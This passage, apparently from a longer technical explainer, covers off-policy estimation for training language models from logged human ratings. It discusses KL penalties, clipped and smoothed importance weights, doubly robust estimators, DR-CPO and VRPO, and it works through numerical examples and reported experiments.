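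PAC-Bayesian bounds replace N with something easier to compute. They treat the model's parameters as random, and the margin grows with the KL divergence between the distribution of those parameters after training and a prior that the developer fixed beforehand. If both distributions are normal with the same variance σ² in every direction, and the prior is centred on the logging policy's parameters θ0, the divergence is ‖θ − θ0‖²/(2σ²), where θ is the centre after training. Aouali and colleagues also propose a simpler objective that penalises this squared distance, the size of the squared importance weights and the bias from altering the weights. Their theory excludes self-normalised weights because each one depends on the whole log. *Bayesian Counterfactual Risk Minimization* excludes them for a similar reason.

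The KL penalty in RLHF measures distance between the texts that two models write, not between their parameters. Applied to a log, the objective becomes

V̂(π) − β × KL(π from π0)

where β now sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty can keep the model within the divergence that the log is large enough to support, by the e^KL rule from the previous section.

However, a KL penalty does not remove propensity overfitting. In the two-reply example, repeating the logged reply and always writing the better one are both 0.69 nats per prompt from the logging policy, so the penalty does not favour the better one. It stops the model partway to repeating the logged replies, when the model has learned more from those rated 0.8 than from those rated 0.2. With the best β, about 0.6, the model's true value is 0.58. Subtracting a baseline of 0.5 from the ratings raises the true value to 0.8 without a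 penalty.

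## What does limiting the weights cost in bias?

A developer can also limit the importance weights, which baselines and penalties leave unchanged, so that no single text dominates the estimate. This lowers the variance but makes the estimate biased.

### Clipping

The simplest change is clipping, which replaces every weight above a threshold M by M:

V̂M(π) = (1/n) × Σ min(wi, M) × ri

An entry with a weight above M loses (w − M) times its rating. The bias is the average of this loss over texts from the logging policy:

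bias = −Σ π0(y) × [w(y) − M] × r(y) = −Σ [π(y) − M × π0(y)] × r(y)

where both sums run over the texts with w(y) > M. Ionides (2008), in *Truncated Importance Sampling*, gives this formula for computer simulations, which use importance weights when the distribution of interest is hard to sample from.

If ratings are never negative, clipping can only bias the estimated value downward. A text whose weight w exceeds the threshold M counts for M/w of what it should, so the reduction is greatest for texts that are much more likely under the new model than under the old one. If ratings run from −1 to 0, clipping makes the new model look better than it is.

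In the three-reply example, clipping at M = 5 changes only the weight of reply C, which drops from 12 to 5. The average estimate falls from 0.76 to 0.445. The bias is −(0.6 − 5 × 0.05) × 0.9 = −0.315, which squares to 0.099. The variance of a single weighted rating falls from 5.36 to 0.92. With n ratings, the mean squared error is 0.099 + 0.92/n with clipping and 5.36/n without it, so clipping is more accurate only when n is below about 45.

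The bias also changes the model that training produces. With M = 5, raising C's probability above 5 × 0.05 = 0.25 doesn't increase the clipped objective, because the gradient of a clipped term is zero. Even with an infinitely long log, the model that maximises the objective writes C 25% of the time and B 75% of the time. Its value is 0.675, while a model that always writes C has a value of 0.9. Training produces the model that always writes C only if M is at least 20.

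### How high should the threshold be?

Ionides shows that for ratings between 0 and 1, the variance of the clipped estimate is at most M/n, where M is the cap on the weights and n is the number of logged ratings. The estimate therefore converges to the true value if M grows without limit as n increases, but more slowly than n.

How fast the clipping threshold should grow with the sample size n depends on how common very large weights are. Suppose the probability density of a weight of size z falls off like z^−(α+2), so that a smaller α means more large weights. If α is below 1, the unclipped weights have infinite variance, and the best threshold grows like n^(1/(1+α)). With α = 0.5, it grows like n^(2/3), and the mean squared error shrinks like n^(−2/3) instead of the usual 1/n. Ionides calls it slightly strange that the worst cases need the least clipping. The threshold has to be high in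 these cases because the bias shrinks very slowly as the threshold rises.

Since α is usually unknown, Ionides recommends M = √n. With this limit, the estimate keeps the usual 1/n rate when the variance is finite and still converges when the variance is infinite. With 100 ratings in the three-reply example, M is 10 and the mean squared error is 0.045, compared with 0.054 for plain IPS. With 144 or more ratings, M is at least 12 and no weights are clipped.

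The developer can also choose M from the data. Ionides estimates the squared bias and the variance for every threshold and picks the one with the lowest sum. In the simulations this worked about as well as a threshold of √n, and both came close to the best possible threshold. Orenstein (2018), in *Robust Importance Sampling with Adaptive Winsorization*, instead picks from a fixed list of thresholds by roughly balancing bias against variance. He proves that this choice is close to optimal for a finite log.

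A small log may contain too little information to choose a threshold this way. In the log with 16 As, 3 Bs and one C, Ionides's estimate of the squared bias is zero for every threshold from 1.33 to 12, because bias cannot be separated from noise with only one large weight. The choice then depends only on the variance estimate, which is smallest at the lowest threshold.

Long texts make the trade-off much worse. At a KL divergence of 10 nats, a typical text from the new model has a weight of about 22,000. With 10,000 ratings, the √n rule sets M at 100, so such a text counts for about 0.5% of what it should. This keeps the variance small, but the estimate loses nearly all of the contribution from the texts that the new model typically writes.

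### Smoother weights

Clipping treats weights of 13 and 13,000 alike if M is 12. Several other methods shrink large weights gradually.

The developer can replace each weight w with a power of it, w^α, where α is between 0 and 1. This shrinks weights above 1 and increases weights below 1, so the bias can be positive or negative. With α = 0.5, the square of the new weight is w, which averages 1, so the variance is at most 1/n for ratings between 0 and 1. The same limit holds for any smaller α. Aouali and colleagues study a variant that applies the power only to the propensity, giving π/π0^α.

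Another way to limit the weights is to use a mixture of π0 and π as the denominator, which gives π/(cπ0 + (1 − c)π) for some c between 0 and 1. This weight never exceeds 1/(1 − c), and the variance is at most 1/((1 − c)n), the same limit as for clipping at M = 1/(1 − c). The mixture also slightly raises weights below 1.

**Implicit exploration.** This method adds a constant γ to the propensity, giving π/(π0 + γ). The bias is −Σ π(y) × r(y) × γ/(π0(y) + γ), so with non-negative ratings the estimate is always too low on average. The variance is at most 1/(γn). The method also has a simple guarantee: for a policy fixed in advance, with probability at least 1 − δ,

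V(π) ≥ estimate − ln(1/δ)/(2γn)

The margin is the same for every policy, so the policy with the highest estimate also has the highest lower bound. The estimate is therefore already pessimistic, and the developer needs no separate penalty.

**Logarithmic smoothing.** Sakhi, Aouali and colleagues (2024), in *Logarithmic Smoothing for Pessimistic Off-Policy Evaluation, Selection and Learning*, looked for the tightest guarantee of this kind. They proved a lower bound on the value for a whole family of altered weights and then worked out which weights make it highest. If the bound uses only the average and the mean square of the weighted ratings, the answer is to clip the product w × r at 1/λ, where λ sets the strength of the method. If the bound uses all higher powers as well, the best choice is to leave the weights alone. The bound then contains the average of

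(1/λ) × log(1 + λ × w × r)

which serves as the new estimate. For small products this is almost exactly w × r, and for large ones it grows only logarithmically. Let S be the average of (wr)²/(1 + λwr). The estimate is too low by at most λS, and its variance is at most S/n, which is never more than V(π)/(λn). The margin in the guarantee is ln(1/δ)/(λn), and the resulting lower bound is always at least as high as the one for implicit exploration with γ = λ/2.

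With 10,000 ratings, λ = 0.01 and 110 candidate policies, this margin is about 0.08 at 95% confidence. With the same values, the bound behind POEM had a term of 1.5. But a small margin alone does not make the bound useful, because the estimate itself may be far too low. *Sequential Off-Policy Learning with Logarithmic Smoothing* (2025) also notes that the guarantee for training contains a variance-like term that does not vanish even when the logging policy is already the best.

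Ionides considered clipping the product of weight and value instead of the weight alone, but decided against it because it tends to cut the values that contribute most to the average. For ratings between 0 and 1, the two kinds of clipping differ little.

**Log-sum-exponential.** Behnamnia, Aminian and colleagues (2025), in *Log-Sum-Exponential Estimator for Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning*, apply the logarithm after averaging:

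−(1/κ) × log[(1/n) × Σ e^(−κ × wi × ri)]

where κ is positive and the formula approaches plain IPS as κ approaches zero. An entry with a huge weighted rating adds almost nothing to the sum, so its exact size hardly matters. The variance is never above that of IPS, and the estimate is too low by at most κ/2 times the mean square of w × r. If that mean square is infinite, the method still has a guarantee, with a slower rate of convergence. Maximising the formula is equivalent to minimising the plain average of e^(−κwr), so it works with small batches, unlike the self-normalised estimate.

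The table applies all these methods to the three replies. For the first five, the setting reduces reply C's weighted rating from 10.8 to 4.5, as clipping at M = 5 does. The log-sum-exponential setting gives the same average estimate as clipping. The last column shows the true value of the model that maximises each objective in an infinitely long log.

| Method | Setting | Average estimate (true value 0.76) | Variance × n | Value of the trained model |
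|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain IPS | none | 0.76 | 5.36 | 0.90 |
| Clipping | M = 5 | 0.445 | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| Power | α = 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.60 |
| Mixture | c = 0.87 | 0.45 | 0.91 | 0.59 |
| Implicit exploration | γ = 0.07 | 0.40 | 0.91 | 0.50 |
| Logarithmic smoothing | λ = 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.92 | 0.59 |
| Log-sum-exponential | κ = 0.21 | 0.445 | 1.01 | 0.60 |

The variances are nearly equal because C causes most of the variance and every method shrinks it by a similar amount. Raising the weights to a power gives the smallest bias, but only because it overstates A's contribution, which cancels part of the error for C.

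The trained models differ more. Implicit exploration is the only method here that produces a model worse than the logging policy, whose value is 0.535. It multiplies each reply's rating by π0/(π0 + γ), which reduces C's rating from 0.9 to 0.375 but A's only from 0.5 to 0.46. The best model under this objective therefore always writes A. Raising only the propensity to a power has the same result when C's weight is also 5. With a long log, a developer would use weaker settings for all the methods, and the trained models would improve.

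Changing only the propensity causes a further problem when the action is a whole text. If propensities are around 10^−50, any ordinary value of γ is far larger, and the weight becomes π/γ. The propensities then no longer affect the objective, which is the deterministic propensity matching objective again, apart from a constant factor. No single γ suits all texts, because ten extra tokens can lower a propensity by a factor of 10^10. Clipping, mixtures, logarithmic smoothing and powers of the whole weight avoid this problem because they depend on the ratio of π to the propensity.

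Logarithmic smoothing and square-root weights still can't recover information missing from the log. For a text with a weight of 22,000 and a rating of 1, logarithmic smoothing with λ = 0.01 keeps 2.5% of the contribution, and taking the square root of the weight keeps 0.7%.

### Does any method win consistently?

Sakhi and colleagues compared bounds using 11 classification datasets, where the only feedback is whether the chosen label was right. On one dataset, with 16,384 log entries, the gap between the bound and the true value was 13.8% for clipping with the older empirical Bernstein bound, 4.9% for clipping with their own bound, and 3.5% for logarithmic smoothing. Most of the improvement therefore came from a tighter bound for nearly the same weights.

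The researchers also used each method to choose among four policies, including the logging policy, in 110 trials. Plain IPS and the self-normalised estimate sometimes selected a policy worse than the logging policy. The lower bounds never did, and logarithmic smoothing found the best policy about as often as the self-normalised estimate. When the researchers trained new policies in 200 trials on four datasets, a version of logarithmic smoothing achieved 37% of the possible improvement over the logging policy, about the same as implicit exploration.

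Aouali and colleagues argue that many earlier comparisons could not separate the effect of a new weight from that of a new training penalty, because researchers typically changed both at once. They derive one PAC-Bayesian bound that covers clipping, powers, mixtures, implicit exploration and plain IPS, and train policies with the same kind of penalty for each. They conclude that standard ways of altering the weights are effective, contrary to the common view that newer ones are needed.

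Behnamnia and colleagues ran a simulation with 1,000 log entries and measured the mean squared error over 10,000 repetitions. They used two reward functions, one of which produces more extreme values than the other. They also trained classifiers on EMNIST, a dataset of handwritten characters, from logs that recorded only whether the chosen label was right. The logging policy in the table was 79.4% accurate. "Power mean" is a family of weights that includes the mixture.

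| Method | Error, milder rewards | Error, extreme rewards | Accuracy, clean log | Accuracy, very inaccurate propensities | Accuracy, half of the positive rewards erased |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clipping | 0.052 | 133.7 | – | – | – |
| Power | 0.054 | 4.23 | 88.4% | 81.1% | 84.4% |
| Power mean | 0.063 | 165.0 | 88.6% | 80.9% | 88.5% |
| Implicit exploration | 0.058 | 1.84 | 87.4% | 77.5% | 83.3% |
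| Logarithmic smoothing | 0.013 | 0.78 | – | – | – |
| Its linear version | 0.082 | 4.69 | 88.6% | 78.4% | 85.8% |
| Log-sum-exponential | 0.009 | 0.67 | 88.6% | 82.2% | 88.7% |

The log-sum-exponential estimator clearly performed best in the simulation, but the simulated rewards had no upper limit, whereas human ratings do. On EMNIST, the researchers tested ten conditions, with two logging policies and various errors in the propensities or rewards. The log-sum-exponential estimator was the most accurate in five, the power mean in four, and another shrinkage method in one. With clean logs, the methods in the table differed little. BanditNet, which had matched full supervision on CIFAR-10 in its own paper, came last in nine of the ten conditions.

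No method is consistently best. The log-sum-exponential estimator has the best record when the propensities or rewards are unreliable, but severe errors in the propensities harmed all the methods. With a better logging policy, which was right 88.1% of the time, every method trained with these severe errors produced a worse classifier than the one it started from.

### Reweighting a reward model's training data

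*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) applies altered importance weights to language models, but to train a reward model rather than to estimate a value. The reward model was trained on pairs of replies from the starting language model. As RLHF changes the language model, its replies become less like those pairs, and the reward model's scores become less accurate.

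The method pauses training, retrains the reward model on the same pairs, and then resumes training. The retraining weights each pair by the product of its two replies' importance weights and requires no new replies or labels.

The researchers used the exact weights in a small test where an action is a point in two dimensions, but for language models they used a mixture denominator with c = 0.9 and raised the weights to the power 0.001. The mixture limits a weight to 10, and 10^0.001 is about 1.002, so no pair can count more than about 0.5% extra. A pair that the current model is e^100 times less likely to write than the starting model still counts about 90% as much as it would without weighting. These limits remove the variance problem, but they also remove nearly all of the correction.

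The method nevertheless outperformed PPO at summarizing Reddit posts. A larger reward model, used in place of human judges, compared the models' summaries with reference summaries. With a 1-billion-parameter model, PPO won 62.9% of comparisons, while the new method won 71.4% with one retraining and 73.6% with two. When GPT-4.1 nano replaced the larger reward model, both for labelling the training pairs and for judging the results, PPO won 57.0% and the new method won 70.4% with two retrainings.

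The weights probably contributed little to this. At each retraining, the method also moves the reference point of the KL penalty to the current model, which lets the model drift further from where it started. In a single-run comparison, the win rate was 59.6% for PPO, 67.5% for PPO with only the new reference point, and 68.6% for the full method with one retraining. The strength of the weights also had no clear effect. Without the mixture, powers of 0.001, 0.003, 0.01 and 0.03 gave win rates of 74.3%, 70.0%, 74.3% and 72.2%. The comparisons do not include a reward model retrained with all weights equal to 1, which would have isolated the weights' contribution.

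### Clipped weights for a decision head

*Learning a calibrated decision head from logged bandit feedback* (Yuan, 2026) tested clipped weights on a much easier problem. A 600-million-parameter language model reads a bank customer's message and gives a probability for each of ten possible topics. The log records the topic the model chose, its exact propensity, and whether the choice was right. Yuan simulated this feedback from known labels.

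The simplest training method uses only the correct choices. Two others also use the incorrect ones, fitting the probability of the chosen topic to the outcome with either a logarithmic or a squared error. Yuan tested each method with and without importance weights capped at 5. The table gives the accuracy on test messages; the original system scored 85.1%.

| Training method | 2,000 entries, no weights | 2,000 entries, weights | 5,000 entries, no weights | 5,000 entries, weights |
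|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right choices only | 89.0% | 89.2% | 90.5% | 90.5% |
| All choices, logarithmic error | 90.7% | 90.6% | 93.3% | 93.0% |
| All choices, squared error | 91.7% | 91.6% | 92.9% | 92.8% |

The weights made no measurable difference, but learning from wrong choices as well as right ones clearly helped. In the first two rows, the weight is one over the propensity, which makes all ten topics count equally. The cap reduced about 12% of these weights. With 5,000 entries, it reduced the weights of 46% of the wrong choices but only about 1% of the right ones. The largest weights went to choices the logging policy rarely made, and because the policy was usually right, those choices were mostly wrong. The cap therefore reduced the influence of the entries from which the system could learn which unlikely topics to rule out.

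However, clipping does not explain the lack of a gain. Each weight in the last row is the current model's probability divided by the propensity. The cap affected fewer than 1% of these weights, but they did not help either. They had little to correct because the logging policy was the starting model itself, with a 10% chance of picking a topic at random. Every topic therefore had a propensity of at least 0.01, so no weight could exceed 100 even without a cap.

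## Can a reward model lower the variance without adding bias?

Limiting the weights makes an estimate steadier but leaves out part of what the new model writes. A reward model can fill in that part, because it predicts ratings even for texts that nobody has rated. The importance weights then only correct the reward model's mistakes.

Write ĝ(y) for the predicted rating of text y. Dudík and colleagues use the name direct method for the estimate that relies on predictions alone, Σ π(y) × ĝ(y). It contains no importance weights, so it varies little, but it is only as accurate as the predictions. Their doubly robust estimate adds an IPS estimate of the prediction errors:

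V̂DR(π) = Σ π(y) × ĝ(y) + (1/n) × Σ w(yi) × [ri − ĝ(yi)]

The first sum runs over all possible texts and the second over the log. The formula reduces to plain IPS if the reward model predicts 0 for every text, and to IPS with a baseline if it predicts the same number β for every text.

Suppose a reward model predicts 0.5, 0.5 and 0.7 for the three replies:

| Reply | Rating | Prediction | Error | Importance weight | Weight × error |
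|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1.33 | 0.13 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 12 | 2.4 |

The predictions alone give 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.62. The correction averages 0.15 × 0.13 + 0.05 × 2.4 = 0.14, which restores the true value of 0.76. The variance of a single entry falls from 5.36 to 0.27, which reduces the variance of the estimate as much as a log 20 times as long would. A log of 17 As and 3 Bs, with no Cs, now gives 0.64 instead of 0.23.

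### Why one correct model is enough

Suppose the developer uses estimated propensities π̂0. Over repeated logs, the doubly robust estimate averages

Σ π(y) × ĝ(y) + Σ π0(y) × [π(y)/π̂0(y)] × [r(y) − ĝ(y)]

Subtracting the true value, Σ π(y) × r(y), leaves

bias = Σ π(y) × [r(y) − ĝ(y)] × [π0(y)/π̂0(y) − 1]

The first bracket is the reward model's error and the second is the relative error in the propensities. The estimate is therefore unbiased if either the reward model or the propensities are right for every text. Dudík and colleagues derived this product for policies that always pick the same action. Dudík, Erhan and colleagues (2015), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization*, extended the analysis to policies that choose at random, as language models do.

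The bias of the doubly robust estimate depends on the product of the errors in the reward model and the propensities, so it is often small when both are slightly wrong. If the developer believes that reply C's propensity is 0.10 when it is 0.05, IPS averages 0.49, but the doubly robust estimate averages 0.70.

With long texts, the product can be large. Propensities that are 5% too low at each of 100 tokens make the second bracket 168. If the reward model's predictions are also 0.01 too low for every text, the doubly robust estimate is too high by 1.68 on a scale from 0 to 1, while an estimate from the predictions alone is off by 0.01. Propensities that are too high do less damage, because they make the weights too small and move the estimate towards the reward model's prediction.

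The same thing happens when overlap fails. If the old system never writes C, the correction leaves out the reward model's error on C, and the estimate averages 0.64, compared with 0.22 for IPS. In the earlier 1,000-comment example, the log contains almost nothing the new model writes. The correction is then almost zero, and the doubly robust estimate is just the reward model's prediction.

The proof also assumes that the reward model does not depend on the log it corrects. A reward model that has memorised the logged ratings makes no errors on them, so the correction is zero and any errors in its predictions for other texts stay in the estimate. Dudík, Erhan and colleagues suggest training the reward model on one part of the data and computing the estimate on the other. Cross-fitting wastes less data by dividing the log into several parts, correcting each part with a reward model trained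 on the rest, and averaging the results. *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) uses cross-fitting to combine a language model's predictions of human ratings with reweighted ratings from people, but for evaluation rather than training.

### How much variance remains

With correct propensities, the variance of the doubly robust estimate is

(1/n) × E[w(y)² × Var(Y | y)] + (1/n) × Var(w(y) × [r(y) − ĝ(y)])

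Only the second part of the variance depends on the reward model. The first part comes from disagreement between readers and is the same as for IPS. In the thumbs-up version of the three-reply example, the first part is 0.72 for a single entry, so the total variance falls from 6.09 to 1.00, a smaller improvement than when all readers agree.

A bad reward model can increase the variance. If the predictions have the wrong sign (−0.5, −0.5 and −0.7), the estimate still averages 0.76, but its variance for a single entry is 16.9, three times that of IPS. A constant can lower the variance more than a sensible reward model does. The best baseline in this example, 0.91, gave a variance of 0.012 because it is almost exactly right for reply C. The variance depends mainly on how accurate the predictions are for texts with large weights, which ordinary reward model training does not optimise for. *A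 Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a 2018 method that instead trains the reward model to minimise the variance of the doubly robust estimate.

Dudík and colleagues tested the method on the nine classification datasets described earlier, which have between 4 and 26 labels. When used to estimate a classifier's error rate, the doubly robust method had a smaller typical error than IPS on seven datasets, tied on one and was slightly worse on one. The gain was much larger in training. Averaged over the nine datasets, the error rate of the trained classifiers fell from 55% to 30% with one learning algorithm and from 71% to 31% with another. In a third test, which estimated a quantity from visits to a web portal, the method's typical error was 13.6% lower than that of IPS.

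No weight in the classification tests could exceed 26, but weights for whole texts can be much larger. Disagreement between readers can then make the estimate too noisy to use, even if the reward model is perfect. In the earlier example of 200 tokens, the mean squared weight was 17,000. If half of all readers press thumbs up for any given text, the variance is 0.25 × 17,000 / n = 4,250 / n, so a standard error of 0.05 requires 1.7 million ratings. A much smaller log usually lacks the texts with large weights, so the correction is usually close to zero and the estimate is almost the same as the reward model's prediction.

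### DR-CPO

Nobody can add up ĝ(y) over all possible texts, so a language model needs a sample in place of the first sum. Drawing it from the model being trained would mean generating new texts after every update. Lin and colleagues avoid this in doubly robust causal preference optimization (DR-CPO) by drawing m texts ỹ1, …, ỹm once from a fixed language model f0. The objective is

(1/n) × Σ w(yi) × [ri − ĝ(yi)] + (1/m) × Σ v(ỹj) × ĝ(ỹj), where v(ỹ) = π(ỹ)/f0(ỹ)

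The second importance weight, v, is needed because the generated texts come from f0, not from the target policy π. The reward model scores these texts, so they need no human ratings.

Their Proposition 4.5 compares the variance with that of IPS, for known propensities and a reward model trained on separate data:

n × [Var(IPS) − Var(DR)] = Var(w × r) − Var(w × (r − ĝ)) − (n/m) × Var(v × ĝ)

Lin and colleagues conclude that DR-CPO has the lower variance when m is much larger than n and the reward model predicts ratings better than a constant would. In the three-reply example, if f0 equals the logging policy, the right-hand side is 5.36 − 0.27 − 3.22 × n/m. DR-CPO's variance is then 3.49/n with as many generated texts as ratings, and 0.59/n with ten times as many.

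For long texts, the first condition is hard to meet because the variance of v, like that of w, can grow exponentially with length. By the e^KL rule, a divergence of 20 nats between π and f0 requires about 485 million generated texts. Generated texts cost much less than human ratings, but that many would still be too expensive. Propensity overfitting can also return. If all the predictions are positive, the model can raise the second term just by making the generated texts more likely.

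The choice of f0 matters for this reason. If training starts from f0, every v starts at 1. Lin and colleagues started training from a fine-tuned model but used a pre-trained model without task-specific fine-tuning as f0, because its texts are more diverse. If fine-tuning had made a typical token 1.2 times as likely, a typical 50-token text from the fine-tuned model would start with a v of about 9,100.

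### Experiments with Llama 2

Lin and colleagues compared four models, all based on Llama 2 7B. One had only ordinary fine-tuning on the dataset's texts. The other three started from that fine-tuned model and used low-rank adaptation to maximise the CPO objective, the DR-CPO objective, or the reward-model term of DR-CPO alone. Lin and colleagues call the last method offline outcome RLHF (OO-RLHF). It learns from a fixed set of texts by f0, whereas ordinary RLHF keeps generating new ones, so beating OO-RLHF does not show that a method would beat ordinary RLHF.

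For the hate speech data, the reward model was also based on Llama 2 7B. Language models predicted the Hong Kong ratings poorly, so the researchers used a linear regression on features from a word list.

In the test, each model completed 2,000 texts per dataset that had been cut at random points. GPT-4 then compared pairs of completions and chose the less hateful text, or the one that argued better for US support of the Hong Kong protesters. The table shows how often the first method won, with 95% confidence intervals.

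| Comparison | Hate speech | Hong Kong |
|---|---|---|
| CPO against fine-tuning | 0.517 (0.495–0.539) | 0.528 (0.506–0.550) |
| DR-CPO against fine-tuning | 0.524 (0.502–0.546) | 0.477 (0.455–0.499) |
| CPO against OO-RLHF | 0.538 (0.516–0.560) | 0.542 (0.520–0.564) |
| DR-CPO against OO-RLHF | 0.560 (0.538–0.582) | 0.482 (0.460–0.504) |
| DR-CPO against CPO | 0.518 (0.496–0.540) | 0.441 (0.419–0.463) |

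On hate speech, DR-CPO beat fine-tuning by a small but statistically significant margin. On the Hong Kong data, CPO beat fine-tuning, also by a small but significant margin, while DR-CPO was significantly worse than both. Lin and colleagues suggest that the Hong Kong reward model was too weak and added noise, which would be consistent with Proposition 4.5. The intervals are as wide as one would expect from 2,000 coin flips, so they do not include differences between training runs. Those differences could matter, because the margins over fine-tuning are only two or three percentage points.

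The judge was also noisy. Thirty people compared 200 pairs of answers from the Hong Kong experiment, with about three people per pair. Agreement, measured by Fleiss' κ (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), was 0.170 between people, 0.219 between people and GPT-4, and 0.192 between GPT-4 and the majority of people. Lin and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 is a reasonable substitute because it agrees with people as well as they agree with each other, but both levels of agreement are low. If both answers are equally common, a κ of 0.170 means that two people agree on 58.5% of pairs. This noise pulls win rates towards 0.5, so the real differences between the models may be larger than those in the table.

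Lin and colleagues also report estimated rewards, which they stabilised numerically:

| Dataset | Training method | "CPO reward" | "OO-RLHF reward" | "DR-CPO reward" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | Fine-tuning | −0.024 | 0.242 | 0.219 |
| Hate speech | OO-RLHF | −0.006 | 0.249 | 0.244 |
| Hate speech | CPO | −0.012 | 0.242 | 0.230 |
| Hate speech | DR-CPO | −0.005 | 0.250 | 0.245 |
| Hong Kong | Fine-tuning | −0.256 | 24.761 | 24.505 |
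| Hong Kong | OO-RLHF | −2.753 | 25.009 | 22.256 |
| Hong Kong | CPO | 1.254 | 24.715 | 25.969 |
| Hong Kong | DR-CPO | 0.269 | 24.893 | 25.162 |

In every row, the last column is the sum of the other two, up to rounding, so the column labelled "CPO reward" is evidently the correction term and not an IPS estimate, which could not be negative for ratings from 0 to 100. The three columns are one estimate and its two parts, so none is independent evidence for the others.

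The correction is meant to catch cases like the one in the Hong Kong rows, where training on the reward model alone raised the reward model's prediction from 24.8 to 25.0 but lowered the corrected estimate from 24.5 to 22.3. GPT-4's choices only partly match these estimates. DR-CPO has a higher estimated reward than fine-tuning on the Hong Kong data, and OO-RLHF has a higher one than CPO on hate speech, but GPT-4 preferred the method with the lower estimate in both cases.

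### Reversing the ratings

If the propensities are right, DR-CPO should work even with a very bad reward model. Lin and colleagues tested this by training the Hong Kong reward model on negated ratings, so that a 60 became −60. The correction term still used the real ratings. For each method, GPT-4 compared 600 pairs of texts. One text in each pair came from a model trained with the normal reward model, and the other came from a model trained with the negated version. CPO has no reward model, so its row compares two separate training runs.

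| Method | Win rate of the normal version |
|---|---|
| CPO | 0.505 (0.465–0.545) |
| DR-CPO | 0.456 (0.416–0.496) |
| OO-RLHF | 0.546 (0.506–0.586) |

Negation harmed OO-RLHF, as expected, but DR-CPO did better with the negated ratings. Lin and colleagues leave this result to future work. Double robustness doesn't explain it, because it guarantees only that the objective stays unbiased, and predictions with the wrong sign tripled the variance in the three-reply example. When ĝ is close to −r, r − ĝ is close to 2r, so the correction becomes roughly the CPO objective with doubled ratings. This might help, because CPO was the better method on this dataset. The other term now makes the general-purpose texts from f0 less likely, which might also help. The improvement could also be due to chance, because the interval only just excludes 0.5.

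Lin and colleagues compare negation to strong confounding, such as hostile users flooding a celebrity's posts with bad ratings. But confounding typically distorts the ratings of some texts more than others, whereas negation reverses every rating regardless of who read the text. Negation also moves the scale from 0–100 to −100–0, a shift that can by itself change what an importance-weighted objective rewards, as earlier sections showed. The experiment is a fair test of a wrong reward model, but it provides little evidence about how well DR-CPO would work when readers choose their own texts.

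The OO-RLHF result is also surprising, because a model trained to maximise the opposite of the intended rating still won 45.4% of comparisons against the normal version. Either the reward model had learned little about the ratings or training had hardly changed the language model, and either problem would limit what these experiments can show about any of the objectives.

*Causal Direct Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (Le, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) handles confounding by adding a known confounder, such as the forum where a question appeared, to the prompt and averaging the DPO objective over its possible values. This requires neither importance weights nor a reward model. On Reddit data, a 3-billion-parameter model trained this way ranked the preferred reply higher in 64.5% of pairs, compared with 58.6% for DPO. Le and colleagues write that CPO often has high variance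 and that DR-CPO is sensitive to a wrong reward model. They did not test either method, because both need individual ratings and their data consist of comparisons.

### Doubly robust estimates for comparisons

Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models*, adapt the estimate to data in which people choose between two replies. In place of an average rating, they estimate the probability that people prefer a reply from the new model to one from the logging policy. Let Y1 and Y2 be two logged replies, let Z be 1 if the person preferred Y1 and 0 otherwise, and let ĝ(a, b) be a model's predicted probability that people prefer a to b. Each logged pair contributes

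½ × E[ĝ(y, Y1) + ĝ(y, Y2)] + ½ × [w(Y1) − w(Y2)] × [Z − ĝ(Y1, Y2)]

where E is the average over replies y from the new model. The first part is the model's prediction and the second corrects it. The bias again depends on the product of the errors in the preference model and in the propensities. The theory assumes an upper limit on the importance weights, though, and in the proof the bound on the bias is proportional to that limit, which can be enormous for long replies.

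To test the estimate, the researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model to continue film reviews and used a sentiment classifier to choose between its continuations. They then trained a new model with DPO and estimated how often the classifier would prefer the new model's continuations. The wrong preference model was a random number between 0 and 1, and the wrong propensities came from the model before fine-tuning. The table gives the mean squared error.

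| Models | 500 pairs | 1,000 pairs | 3,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.0004 |
| Wrong preference model | 0.025 | 0.019 | 0.017 |
| Wrong propensities | 0.067 | 0.021 | 0.008 |
| Both wrong | 0.265 | 0.069 | 0.046 |

One correct model was much better than none. But with the wrong preference model, the error levelled off at about 0.13 (the square root of 0.017) instead of shrinking towards zero as the theory predicts. This is probably because the researchers clipped the weights at 100, or at 40 when the propensities were wrong, and the guarantee holds only for exact weights. A good reward model also reduces the bias from clipping, because each clipped entry loses (w − M) times the prediction error instead of (w − M) times the rating. With M = 5 in the three-reply example, the bias is −0.07 instead of −0.315.

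For training, Xu and colleagues draw two or three new replies per prompt from the current model at each step. This removes the second importance weight of DR-CPO but requires as much new text as ordinary RLHF. They also limit the remaining weight to between 0.04 and 2.5, which is severe for whole replies. At a divergence of only 1 nat, a typical reply from the new model has a weight of about 2.7, above the upper limit. The trained model therefore gets only a small part of the correction that makes the estimate doubly robust.

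The new method still won between 57.5% and 98.5% of comparisons against seven variants of DPO at summarising Reddit posts, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. The most informative result is its 57% win rate against PPO in dialogue, because both methods used the same reward model. Even this comparison does not isolate the effect of the correction, since PPO maximises the predicted reward while the new method maximises the predicted probability of winning.

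### Reducing the variance without importance weights

*Robust Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Large Language Models Fine-Tuning* (Ye, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) introduces variance-reduced preference optimization (VRPO), which uses a second model to make the training loss of an existing method, such as DPO, less noisy, rather than to estimate the value of a new policy.

The developer first trains an auxiliary model to predict which of two replies people prefer. The loss to be minimised then has three parts:

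loss on the human labels − expected loss on the same pairs + expected loss on new pairs

The expected losses use the auxiliary model's predicted probabilities in place of human labels. The new pairs come from the reference policy, which also generated the logged pairs, so the last two parts cancel on average. If the auxiliary model is accurate, the first two parts vary together and their difference is small. The developer can make the third part as precise as needed by generating more pairs.

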